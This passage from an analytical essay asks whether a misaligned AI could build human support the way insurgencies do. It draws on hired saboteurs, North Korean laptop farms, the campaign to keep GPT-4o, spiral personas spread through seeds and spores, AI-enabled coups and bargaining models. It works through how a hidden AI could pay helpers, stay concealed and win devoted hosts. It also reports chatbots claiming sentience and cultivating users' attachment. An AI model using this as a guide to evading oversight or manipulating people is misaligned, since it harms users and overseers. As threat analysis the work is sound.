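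The judge sentenced Earl to 17 years and Reeves to 12. Both had admitted offences under the National Security Act, the British law against working for hostile states. The men they recruited faced arson charges instead. The people carrying out a job did not need to know who wanted it done, because it had reached them through two layers of recruiters.

Other recruits started with smaller jobs. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 members of a network that had recruited largely through Telegram, and gave them sentences of 13 months to six years. Several had begun by putting up posters or graffiti for a few dollars each, and the network later placed cameras along railways that carried aid to Ukraine. Each job was only somewhat worse than the one before, and by the time a recruit understood whom he was helping, he had already done enough to fear the police.

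In Lithuania, prosecutors said two Ukrainian teenagers were promised €10,000 and a BMW for attacks that included a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024. A court sentenced one of them, who had been 17 at the time, to three years and four months. In Poland, a Ukrainian named Serhiy S. got eight years for planning sabotage, including a fire he never lit at a paint factory in Wrocław. A contact on Telegram had offered him $4,000 to set that fire.

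In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press, using a broader definition, had mapped 145 incidents by the end of 2025. Both counts include only cases that officials or researchers connected to Russia. They leave out recruits who took an advance and disappeared, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. In *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2025), Kacper Rekawek, Julian Lanchès and Maria Zotova found that money usually mattered more than ideology to the people involved.

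Losing these recruits does Russia little harm because their handlers are in Russia, where European police can't reach them. When a court jails an arsonist, the handler can open a new account and look for another. An AI would have no body to arrest, but it would need computers, and a helper who knew where they were or who paid for them could do it far more harm than Earl could do to his handler. Russia also has a state budget, a territory and an army, so its success with hired strangers is weak evidence of how a force with none of these would fare.

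### Laptop hosts for North Korea

North Korea's position is closer to an AI's, because it needs workers who can pass as Americans. Its government sends skilled programmers abroad to take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed names. The employer mails a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home, where an American host keeps it running so the programmer appears to be working from the United States.

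Christina Chapman of Arizona became a host after a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be "the U.S. face" of a company. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme ran for three years, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million from 309 American businesses. Agents who searched her home in October 2023 found more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, which appears to be roughly what she had earned and is about 1 per cent of what the scheme brought in.

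Other hosts earned much less. In November 2025 three men pleaded guilty in Georgia to lending their identities to such workers and keeping laptops at home. Two of them had also taken drug tests for the workers. One, a serving American soldier, received at least $51,397, and the others received about $4,500 and $3,450. The Justice Department says the jobs paid about $1.28 million in salaries, so the three men together kept less than 5 per cent.

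These were not isolated cases. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

| Helper | Task | Payment | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, England | Organised a warehouse fire | Disputed by the handler | 17 years |
| Teenager in Lithuania | Set fire to a shop | Promised €10,000 and a car, with an accomplice | 3 years 4 months |
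| Serhiy S., Poland | Planned a factory fire | Offered $4,000 | 8 years |
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | Hosted laptops for three years | About $177,000 | 8 years 6 months |

The table shows that some people will risk years in prison for little money. It includes only people who were caught, so it can't show how often such helpers get away with it.

The North Korean scheme matters for AI because it solves the problem of legal identity. An AI that can program well could do the same kind of remote job, but it would also need someone to lend a name, receive a laptop and open a bank account. It could run many copies of itself, whereas North Korea needs many programmers. The host would not have to know that the worker was a machine, just as Chapman's employers did not mind what she believed as long as the laptops stayed on.

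### A payroll for a thousand people

Suppose an AI hired 1,000 people for 20 hours a week at $25 an hour. It would pay $500,000 a week, or $26 million a year, which is $26,000 per person. The hourly rate is an assumption. It matches RentAHuman's median price, but most of those prices were for a whole task, however long it took. Hiring 20,000 people, a force as large as Renamo's, on the same terms would cost $520 million a year.

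The $26 million covers wages for people who think the job is ordinary. Anyone who knew the truth should want more. If a helper faced a 20 per cent chance each year of a five-year sentence, and wanted $50,000 for every year spent in prison, he would want another $50,000 a year for the risk alone. The payroll would rise to $76 million. The recruits in Europe accepted far less, probably because they were young or desperate, or did not expect to be caught. An AI could look for such people too, but they tend to be careless, like the arsonist who filmed his own crime.

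A $26 million payroll is small for a large company but a lot for a fugitive. The scheme Chapman took part in brought in about $5.7 million a year, enough to pay 218 of the 1,000 people. An AI would also have to pay for the computers it ran on before it could pay anyone.

### Can an AI earn its own money?

AI agents were poor at running businesses on their own in 2026, at least in public tests. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them for profit with real customers. In early December it displayed 15 of them, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. All 15 were losing money, $2,742 in total, and they had made 12 sales between them. New businesses often lose money at first, but most of these had not yet found a customer.

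Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, five months after Luna began. The balance had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended.

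Luna was better at hiring people than at selling to them. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it recruited two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An AI in hiding would have no company to sign the contracts. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

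AI does better at running simpler businesses. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that after a year of using AI to run a vending machine at Anthropic's office, he did not think humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and AI models have done less well in simulations. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and four did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules. In *Business Arena* (Xie, Zhang and Xing, 2026), models bought from suppliers and sold abroad, and even the best fell well short of strategies people had designed.

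But the models are improving quickly. In the simulated online shop of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of five attempts and finished with an average of ¥258,000. The same company's later model, Fable 5, never went bankrupt and finished with ¥805,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1.43 million, about twice as much as GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since. In April, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long, partly because they build on their own earlier mistakes. That was a fair assessment then, but it could be out of date within a year.

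These tests also concern honest trade, in which an AI has to find something people want to buy, but a misaligned AI could instead steal or take a salaried job under a borrowed name. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the MATS research programme reported that AI agents had found ways to take $4.6 million from simulated copies of blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The same sum in real money would cover the $26 million annual payroll for about nine weeks. Theft also prompts the victims and the police to investigate, which could expose an AI that is trying to stay hidden.

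### Paid helpers under pressure

Payment works well for separate tasks. A worker who photographs a building or receives a parcel doesn't need to know why, and an employer can divide a project so that each worker sees only a small part. The JURIST commentary raises this as a concern, because it leaves no worker who understood enough to be blamed or to raise the alarm. In guerrilla terms, such workers are active supporters without knowing it. They will help for money and a plausible story, whereas Mao's peasants had to be aroused and organised first.

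A worker who doesn't know an AI's secret can't reveal it, but he has no reason to protect his employer once the police question him. He probably still has the messages, the photographs he sent as proof and a record of the payment. JURIST found that RentAHuman paid through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which investigators can trace. Each worker would know very little, but investigators could combine reports from many workers, as the AI did.

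A payroll of 1,000 also means 1,000 people who might notice something odd. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that nobody had reported anything would be 37 per cent after one month and about six in a million after a year. Most reports would sound trivial, and a busy police force might ignore them for a long time. The AI would be in danger once somebody realised that several of them described the same employer.

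Helpers who know the work is illegal have a stronger reason to keep quiet, because talking would mean confessing to a crime. According to the indictment, Chapman told her contacts in 2023 that she was worried about prison, yet she carried on. Her case is good evidence that money can keep someone quiet for years when nobody is questioning them. But the authorities can give helpers reasons to talk. In May 2024 the US State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the North Korean scheme, about 28 times what Chapman seems to have earned from it. Prosecutors can also offer a shorter sentence, which no employer can match. In the model of informing in Iraq, people who do not lean towards the rebels will inform for almost any benefit, and a hired helper may be such a person.

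Guevara's band had the same problem when the Bolivian army offered farmers more than the guerrillas did. A government can nearly always outbid a hidden force, and it can make its offer in public. The hidden force has to find each helper separately and hope he doesn't look for a better offer.

Paid helpers also tend to stay loyal only while the money lasts. The man who released the lobster complained online within days that he hadn't been paid. An AI that could offer only wages would attract the kind of opportunists Weinstein describes. Its income could also stop without warning if a bank froze an account or a platform banned it. At $500,000 a week, a reserve of $2 million would last a month. After that, the AI would have 1,000 former employees, some owed money and many able to describe what they had done.

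A sudden attack might be over before any of this mattered, because it would need people to do only a few tasks, on time and with no chance to reflect. Under a protracted strategy, every helper would have months or years in which they might be questioned, go unpaid or hear about a reward. Villagers who sheltered guerrillas out of sympathy had a stake in the guerrillas winning, whereas someone paid by the hour would lose a source of income and could probably find another.

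## Companionship: the users who fought to keep GPT-4o

Affection might give an AI helpers with a personal stake in its survival, which wages cannot buy. A worker who loses one employer can look for another, but a person who has grown fond of a particular chatbot may feel that nothing can replace it. The largest test so far is the campaign to save GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Many ChatGPT users came to regard the model as a friend or partner. They were unpaid and knew they were defending a machine.

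### Two removals

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, as Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI responded within days by restoring the model, but only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

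Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users attached to GPT-4o probably cared most about those conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 200 million users a day, that would be 200,000 people. The percentage understates demand because free users could not choose the model.

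Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in revolt shortly before the deadline, partly because they found the replacement cold. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement date, but this time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that programmers could still use GPT-4o through the company's API, a paid service that connects other software to its models. OpenAI has since begun to close that route too. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the oldest version, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a trade blog, says the remaining versions will shut down on 14 January 2027.

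### What the campaigners wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the 1,482 English posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent practical dependence on it. One user wrote of a chatbot character, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

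Only 55 posts, fewer than 4 per cent, were about getting work done faster or automating it. Most of the other posts in the practical category were coded as being about users feeling valued and understood, which could just as well count as attachment.

Some of the anger was about choice. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", about half (16) also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. The group is small, but it suggests that part of the movement was an ordinary consumer protest. A similar petition appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of an older voice feature. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) bases its case mainly on work, education and accessibility, and hardly mentions affection.

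Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why attached users protested instead of leaving. Unhappy customers can go elsewhere (exit) or complain (voice). Someone who wanted a good writing assistant could try a rival company's model, but someone who believed that a companion existed only in GPT-4o couldn't move it to another model and could only complain to OpenAI.

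Wu's study covers 61,846 original posts from the campaign, made by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights. Of the posts that made a demand, 42 per cent asked for access to the model and 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility.

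Both studies count posts, and a few people posted a great deal. Ten accounts wrote 28 per cent of Lai's sample, and the average account in Wu's wrote almost ten posts. Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model, because a hashtag search finds only people who used the hashtag. If GPT-4o had 200,000 daily users at the end, Wu's 6,270 accounts would equal about 3 per cent of them. Wu also used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. One person rechecked a sample of 200, but checked only how the model had sorted the reasons given, so the figures on demands are less reliable.

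GPT-4o probably wrote some of the pleas for its own return. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), an article by the researcher Adele Lopez, reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" received private messages asking for the model back and thought many of them were "clearly written by 4o". Users who wanted to complain may have asked their favourite chatbot to draft the message, so this does not mean the model was campaigning for itself. But having a chatbot write the messages makes protesting easier and can make a small group look large.

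### Spiral personas

Some users went much further than signing petitions for a chatbot and posted on Reddit on behalf of personas that claimed to be conscious. A persona is a character, with a name and a way of speaking, that a model keeps up during a conversation. Lopez began tracking these users in 2025 and, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), called the characters spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals.

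She found almost no such cases before January 2025. Cases multiplied at the start of April, days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and most involved that model. A typical case then developed over about five months, though the timing varied.

In April, users would announce that a chatbot had "awakened". Some had pasted in a prompt someone else had written to produce this effect, but it usually seemed to happen without such a prompt.

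In May the user introduced the character on Reddit, often with a long manifesto written by the chatbot. The user posted less and less about earlier interests and began signing posts jointly with the character as a "dyad".

In June many pairs started a project. Some spread "seeds", prompts that bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, about half worked. Others made "spores", files that describe one character in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another company's model. Users also founded forums and published bills of rights for AI, including rights to exist and to have a memory. In her 2026 article, Lopez estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project.

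By July, chatbots were writing nearly everything some of these accounts posted. Users copied messages back and forth so that two characters could talk to each other. One such conversation switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Lopez decoded it and found a ban on lethal force and a plan for publicity, with three posts a day on X and one comment a day on Reddit. Each recruit's first task was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report back. The users probably didn't know what they were passing on, though anyone who recognised the code could have decoded it in seconds.

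Then, in August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Many users grieved, and some joined the campaign to bring it back. Others drifted back to their old interests, and about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting about spirals.

Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand, and used no AI tools in case they misled her. She told a reader who asked for numbers that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between about 2,000 and some tens of thousands in all. The recorded cases are good evidence that the pattern recurred among people who did not know one another, but she looked for accounts that fitted it, so they are a poor guide to how common it was. She also relied on public posts, so she missed anyone who served a persona in private, and those people would be the most useful to a hidden AI.

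### Why would anyone post on a chatbot's behalf?

Lopez's own explanation is that these characters act as parasites, mostly without intent. She thinks most of them feed their users' false beliefs and lead them to create more such characters, which harms the users. She also considers whether the characters are friends with real wants, or whether they are preparing for a takeover by later AI systems. She found documents about replacing human civilisation, but considered them too silly to be serious plans.

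A reader known as nostalgebraist objected that the comparison with parasites ignores what the users believed. If someone thinks a conscious being is trapped and asking for help, posting strange texts for it is reasonable, even if the altruism is misguided. Lopez replied that good motives do not make the relationship harmless. She also thought many users acted partly because the chatbot had made them feel important.

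Role-play could explain the texts. Language models learn from science fiction and mystical writing, and they can continue a story about an awakening machine as readily as any other story. One user who had believed for six months that ChatGPT was conscious asked it whether any of this was real. It replied, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez points out that this reply may have been another attempt to please the user. If so, neither the claims of consciousness nor the retraction reveals much about what the model wanted, if it wanted anything.

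Selection could explain the spread without anyone intending it. People repost some prompts and ignore others, so after a few months only the reposted ones are still circulating. But for the pattern to sustain itself this way, each case would have to lead to at least one more. If only 30 per cent of cases produce a project, each project would need to bring in more than three people on average. Since most cases seem to have begun without a seed, GPT-4o itself was probably the main source. The decline after August fits that view, although some users would have lost interest anyway.

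These explanations can all be partly true. Altruism explains why a user posts, role-play explains where the words come from, and selection explains why certain prompts became common. Altruism matters most for an AI that needs followers, because a person who believes he is rescuing someone may carry on without pay and even when strangers mock him. Moderators removed many of these posts from ordinary forums, and the users set up their own forums.

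### How the conversations deepen the bond

Public posts show little of how people reach this point. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the private conversations of 19 people who, according to them or their families, were psychologically harmed by using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o was the model in 81 per cent of the chats.

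All 19 users expressed friendship towards their chatbot and treated it as if it were sentient. The chatbots encouraged this. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

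Some of these users also devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One user asked for a text that would keep a character's personality intact despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into many conversations and kept refining it. Users often feared that a developer would erase their companion.

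Moore and colleagues chose people who had come to harm, so the figures aren't evidence about the average user. They also don't prove that affectionate messages lengthen conversations, because people who are already absorbed may be both more affectionate and slower to stop.

An experiment provides better evidence of cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of a Singaporean chatbot to either a warm, empathetic persona or a neutral one, both running on the same model. Over 18 days, the warm persona increased the number of exchanges by 24 per cent. So friendliness alone can bring people back more often. But using a chatbot more takes far less commitment than making sacrifices for it, and in this case the company decided how friendly the chatbot would be.

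### What attachment won

The campaign of August 2025 reversed OpenAI's decision within days, which few customers of a large company manage, and kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. That is a real gain for a weak side that is playing for time. OpenAI says the feedback also shaped the personality of its later models.

OpenAI gave up little by reversing its decision, however. It already had the model, and restoring it only for subscribers gave people a reason to keep paying. The August protest also included people who had simply lost a familiar tool overnight. By February many of them had presumably moved on, and OpenAI could argue that its new models addressed the original complaints. The campaigners who remained were more devoted and posted more than ever, but they won no concessions.

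The users' visible devotion may have hurt their cause, because a developer that sees strong attachment as a sign of danger has another reason to withdraw the model that inspires it. According to Wu, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. In November 2025 roon wrote of GPT-4o that it was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

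In guerrilla terms, GPT-4o had popular support but almost no tangible support, because its users could speak up for the model but could not run it. Throughout the reprieve, OpenAI kept the model's files on machines it controlled, decided which conversations GPT-4o would handle, and chose when to retire it.

The campaign also did not test whether attached people can keep a secret. Everything it achieved came from publicity, which a hidden AI has to avoid. Devoted users can also change their minds. Lopez describes one who publicly apologised for his earlier posts and said that ChatGPT had been lying to him. Moore and colleagues' study was possible only because people handed over their conversations. A former believer may have months of messages to show investigators, far more evidence than a hired helper could give by describing a single errand.

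### If users could run the model themselves

In October 2026 a longtime campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights. 量子位 reports that he did not ask for the training data or methods. He compared his request to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

This would have changed the campaigners' position completely. GPT-4o would have become an open-weight model, which they could run themselves without persuading anyone.

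Larger models need more expensive hardware. The model in Li and colleagues' experiment has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. People used even this small model more when it had a warm persona. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, would take up 500 gigabytes and need a specialised server.

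A modest group of supporters could rent several such servers. Suppose one costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. If the owners of all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study each gave $20 a month, they would raise about $1.5 million a year, enough for eight servers. Many would not pay, but about 730 regular donors giving that amount could pay for one server.

| Need | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | An open-weight companion |
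|---|---|---|
| Computers | Only OpenAI's | Users' own or rented |
| Copies | OpenAI decides | Anyone can make them |
| Money | Subscriptions go to OpenAI | Users can pay for servers |
| Protection from shutdown | Public pressure on one company | Copies in many places |
| Silence | Useless to a public campaign | Possible, if owners want it |

There would also be fewer witnesses, because the owner might be the only person who knows what a model on his home computer is doing, and he wants it there. If he also gave it internet access and the use of his bank account, he would provide the legal identity that an AI cannot get for itself. One devoted owner could meet several needs that would otherwise require separate helpers.

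The owner would still be in control, though. He could switch the computer off, change the model's instructions or lose interest. Few campaigners seem to have wanted to host the model themselves. Only 3.5 per cent of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. Most people wanted OpenAI to keep providing the service. That may partly reflect what they thought they could get, and an AI that needed only a handful of hosts would not need the majority to be willing.

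Lopez expects spiral personas to survive in open models even if the big companies suppress them. Users have already moved their characters to rival systems using spores. The move preserves a description of the character, which a different model then performs. That may be enough for a user who thinks the persona is the companion, but the user who said that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o would consider it an imitation.

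### Who owns a companion?

The company behind an AI companion can fail, as Character.AI did in 2026. Its users create fictional characters and talk to them, sometimes for hours a day. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

The assets Character.AI had for sale included its users' conversations. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the top legal officers of 42 American states objected. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it,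 except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A court still has to approve the sale.

Users had invented many of the characters and supplied half of every conversation, but the company owned the platform and could auction it. Users' affection helped make the platform worth buying, and the new owner now benefits from it. The new owner can also alter the characters, raise the price or close the service.

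An organised group might have been able to raise the money. If 32,000 users had each put in $1,000, they could have matched the bid, though they would then have had to pay to run the service. But people who each talk to a companion alone have no treasurer or lawyer, and they may not know one another. Renamo, by contrast, could deal with a whole district through its chiefs. An AI that wanted its admirers to buy its servers would first have to organise them.

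### Loyalty to the companion, support for its aims

A user may want an AI companion to survive without wanting it to achieve its goals, just as someone may love a bank-robbing brother and hide him from the police without wanting him to rob banks. A misaligned AI could use that kind of loyalty for shelter or political protection. The loyalty would be less useful for an attack, because the user might refuse to take part or feel betrayed on learning of it.

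The two overlap most when the aim is survival. Users of spiral personas spread seeds and made spores, often after the chatbot had suggested a project, so some people did adopt goals that came from a machine. Those goals were mild and flattering to users, who could feel like champions of a new form of life. None of the cases Lopez describes shows a user knowingly harming other people to advance a chatbot's plan.

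Moore and colleagues do describe one man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and who wrote about killing its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her. His rage came from grief rather than from any plan of hers. An AI could hardly rely on a helper in that state, and a threat against a company's staff would bring the police to the computer the AI most wanted to keep hidden.

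Attachment can also be too specific to help an AI build a following. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were resisting its replacement by GPT-5, a more capable model from the same developer. If GPT-5 had been a misaligned AI seeking followers, these users would have been among the hardest to win over. Even two people devoted to GPT-4o could be devoted to different characters, each with its own name and shared history. Neither would feel much loyalty to a third user's chatbot, although it ran on the same model.

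## Doing without supporters: sponsors and automated labour

The people who loved GPT-4o could not run it themselves, and OpenAI ran it mainly because customers paid. An AI might therefore manage without anybody's affection if some organisation found it useful, and it would need people even less if machines could do their work. Either possibility could undermine step 4 of the argument, which is that a misaligned AI has no substitute for a supporting population.

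### Sponsors who want the work done

A company that sells an AI's services already gives it chips, electricity, money and a legal identity. The company need not share the AI's aims or even know them. A government that feared falling behind a rival might provide the same things, even to a model whose behaviour worried it.

Foreign sponsors of past insurgencies dropped them when the sponsors' interests changed. An AI's sponsor would also have a reason to drop it whenever a better model came out. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after releasing it. South Africa had no substitute for Renamo, but a ministry that wants code or analysis can buy it from several developers. Such a sponsor would probably support a protracted strategy only while the AI remained among the most capable models.

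Some sponsors might want power more than profit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that AI labour could remove a ruler's need for human followers. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or go on strike. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed only the ruler, he would not need anyone else's consent, and he could later replace even the allies who had helped him seize power.

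The report also estimates the size of such a workforce. By 2030 the biggest AI company may be able to perform 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion people. This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even its low end is fifty times the size of Renamo's army.

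All this depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at work such as weapons design and strategy, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Someone would also have to put these systems into an army or a government, where they would face close scrutiny. Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny during a war or other crisis.

### Loyalty to a faction

An AI that serves a would-be dictator is dangerous, but it is a tool of a human faction, which supplies it and decides its purpose. A misaligned AI in the same position would use the faction for its own ends. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the two by their origins. Someone deliberately builds a secret loyalty into an AI, whereas a misaligned AI's aims emerge unintentionally from training. An outsider might see no difference until the ruler ordered the AI to shut down.

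One case can turn into the other. People might use an AI to stage a coup without noticing that they had failed to align it. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could succeed, and the AI could then take power from the new ruler. He would struggle to resist, because he would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who might have helped him.

Fewer people would attempt a coup with an AI if they knew it was misaligned. A misaligned AI therefore benefits most from a sponsor who is mistaken about what they are sponsoring. Such a sponsor can substitute for popular support, but the sponsorship could end as soon as the sponsor discovers the mistake.

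### What dependence is worth

Some people hope that AI's need for human workers will keep relations between the two good for both. Mohseni (2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be alone.

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If humans get enough to keep working and maintaining the infrastructure, the AI is fully productive. Otherwise it produces only a fraction, θ, of what it could. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

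Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. If it gives them a share *x*, it keeps 1 − *x* and uses that at full productivity. If it gives them nothing, it keeps everything but is only θ times as productive. It therefore gains from co-operating only if *x* is below 1 − θ.

Humans gain only if *x* is more than the share of resources they need to be as well off as they were before AI. The share they need shrinks as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, if resources become five times as productive, humans need a fifth of them to be as well off as before.

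Under Theorem 1, a deal can benefit both sides only if there is a gap between these two limits. The AI's capability does not matter directly, because greater capability multiplies what it produces with people and without them by the same factor.

The theorem also covers threats. If humans could destroy part of what the AI could produce, the AI would concede more to avoid a fight. The table assumes that humans need more than 20 per cent of the resources to be better off than before, and 5 per cent to keep working.

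| AI's independence (θ) | Most it will concede | If humans can destroy 15% of its potential output | If they can destroy 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 45% | 31.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% | 11.5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 15% | 1.5% |

At θ = 0.9, people get their 20 per cent only if they can do serious damage. The last column shows their position if the AI becomes ten times as productive but the amount they can destroy stays the same.

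Even a deal that is possible may not be the one people get. An AI with enough bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could get by refusing to deal, whichever was more. They could end up worse off than before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. Renamo taxed some villages on much the same terms.

An AI's dependence on people also gives some of them far more leverage than others. If the AI can get the same input from several groups, those groups undercut one another until none of them gains from the trade. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. A small group in that position might benefit from a misaligned AI while most people did badly, which would give the group a reason to sponsor the AI.

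Under the assumptions of Theorem 5, people can halt the development of more independent AI after a first period. They will do so if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Both sides might prefer to continue on terms that protected people, but the AI cannot credibly promise to keep those terms once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore wants binding commitments while people still have leverage, because later they would have to negotiate those commitments from a weak position.

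Theorem 1 follows almost arithmetically from the model's set-up. The claim that mutualism will break down depends on two premises that the model does not derive: more capable AI will need people less, and people will be able to do it less damage relative to its output. If the economy keeps creating tasks that only people can do, θ may never get near 1. Theorem 1 does not require an AI's goals to be insatiable. Mohseni assumes this only to show that AI would eventually need almost perfect alignment.

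An AI that no longer depended on people would not necessarily harm them, since it could leave them alone if it wanted nothing they had. Mohseni accepts this but notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though nobody was hostile to the animals.

### People who restore what they like

In the same month, two MIT researchers published *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which models AIs that need not bargain with people or even reason about them. The model groups AI systems that share a training recipe into lineages. Each copy in a lineage either uses some of its resources to help humans or puts them all into making more copies. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and people then restore some of the copies, favouring those that helped them.

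Helping people therefore works like insurance. It uses a little of the lineage's resources in normal times and benefits the lineage after a failure. Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people are the lineage's only means of recovery and always restore the right copies, the lineage that grows fastest helps people 20 per cent of the time (2 divided by 10).

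That share falls to zero if people choose correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. It also falls to zero once the lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, however well they choose. Lo and Zhao add that people may stop choosing carefully, because judging which systems deserve help takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

Perhaps the nearest real case is from August 2025, when users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. But many wanted it back for its warmth. If users press companies to restore the models they like, rather than the ones that do them good, that pressure would reward charm.

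In this model, an AI that depends entirely on people to recover from failures cannot drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer copies of the AI, so failures shrink its population and it does less harm. Once an AI can recover unaided, the outcome can favour either side. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the failures. People pulled ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. Early failures helped people by slowing the AI's growth.

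Lo and Zhao warn that their parameters are hard to estimate and that the thresholds are not forecasts. In both models, dependence protects people, but the protection fades. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models show only what would follow if AI learned to look after itself, not whether it will.

### War as a failed bargain

An AI and humanity could be rivals for years without fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks when they would fight. He considers only AIs of roughly human-level power, because an AI far stronger than people would have little reason to bargain.

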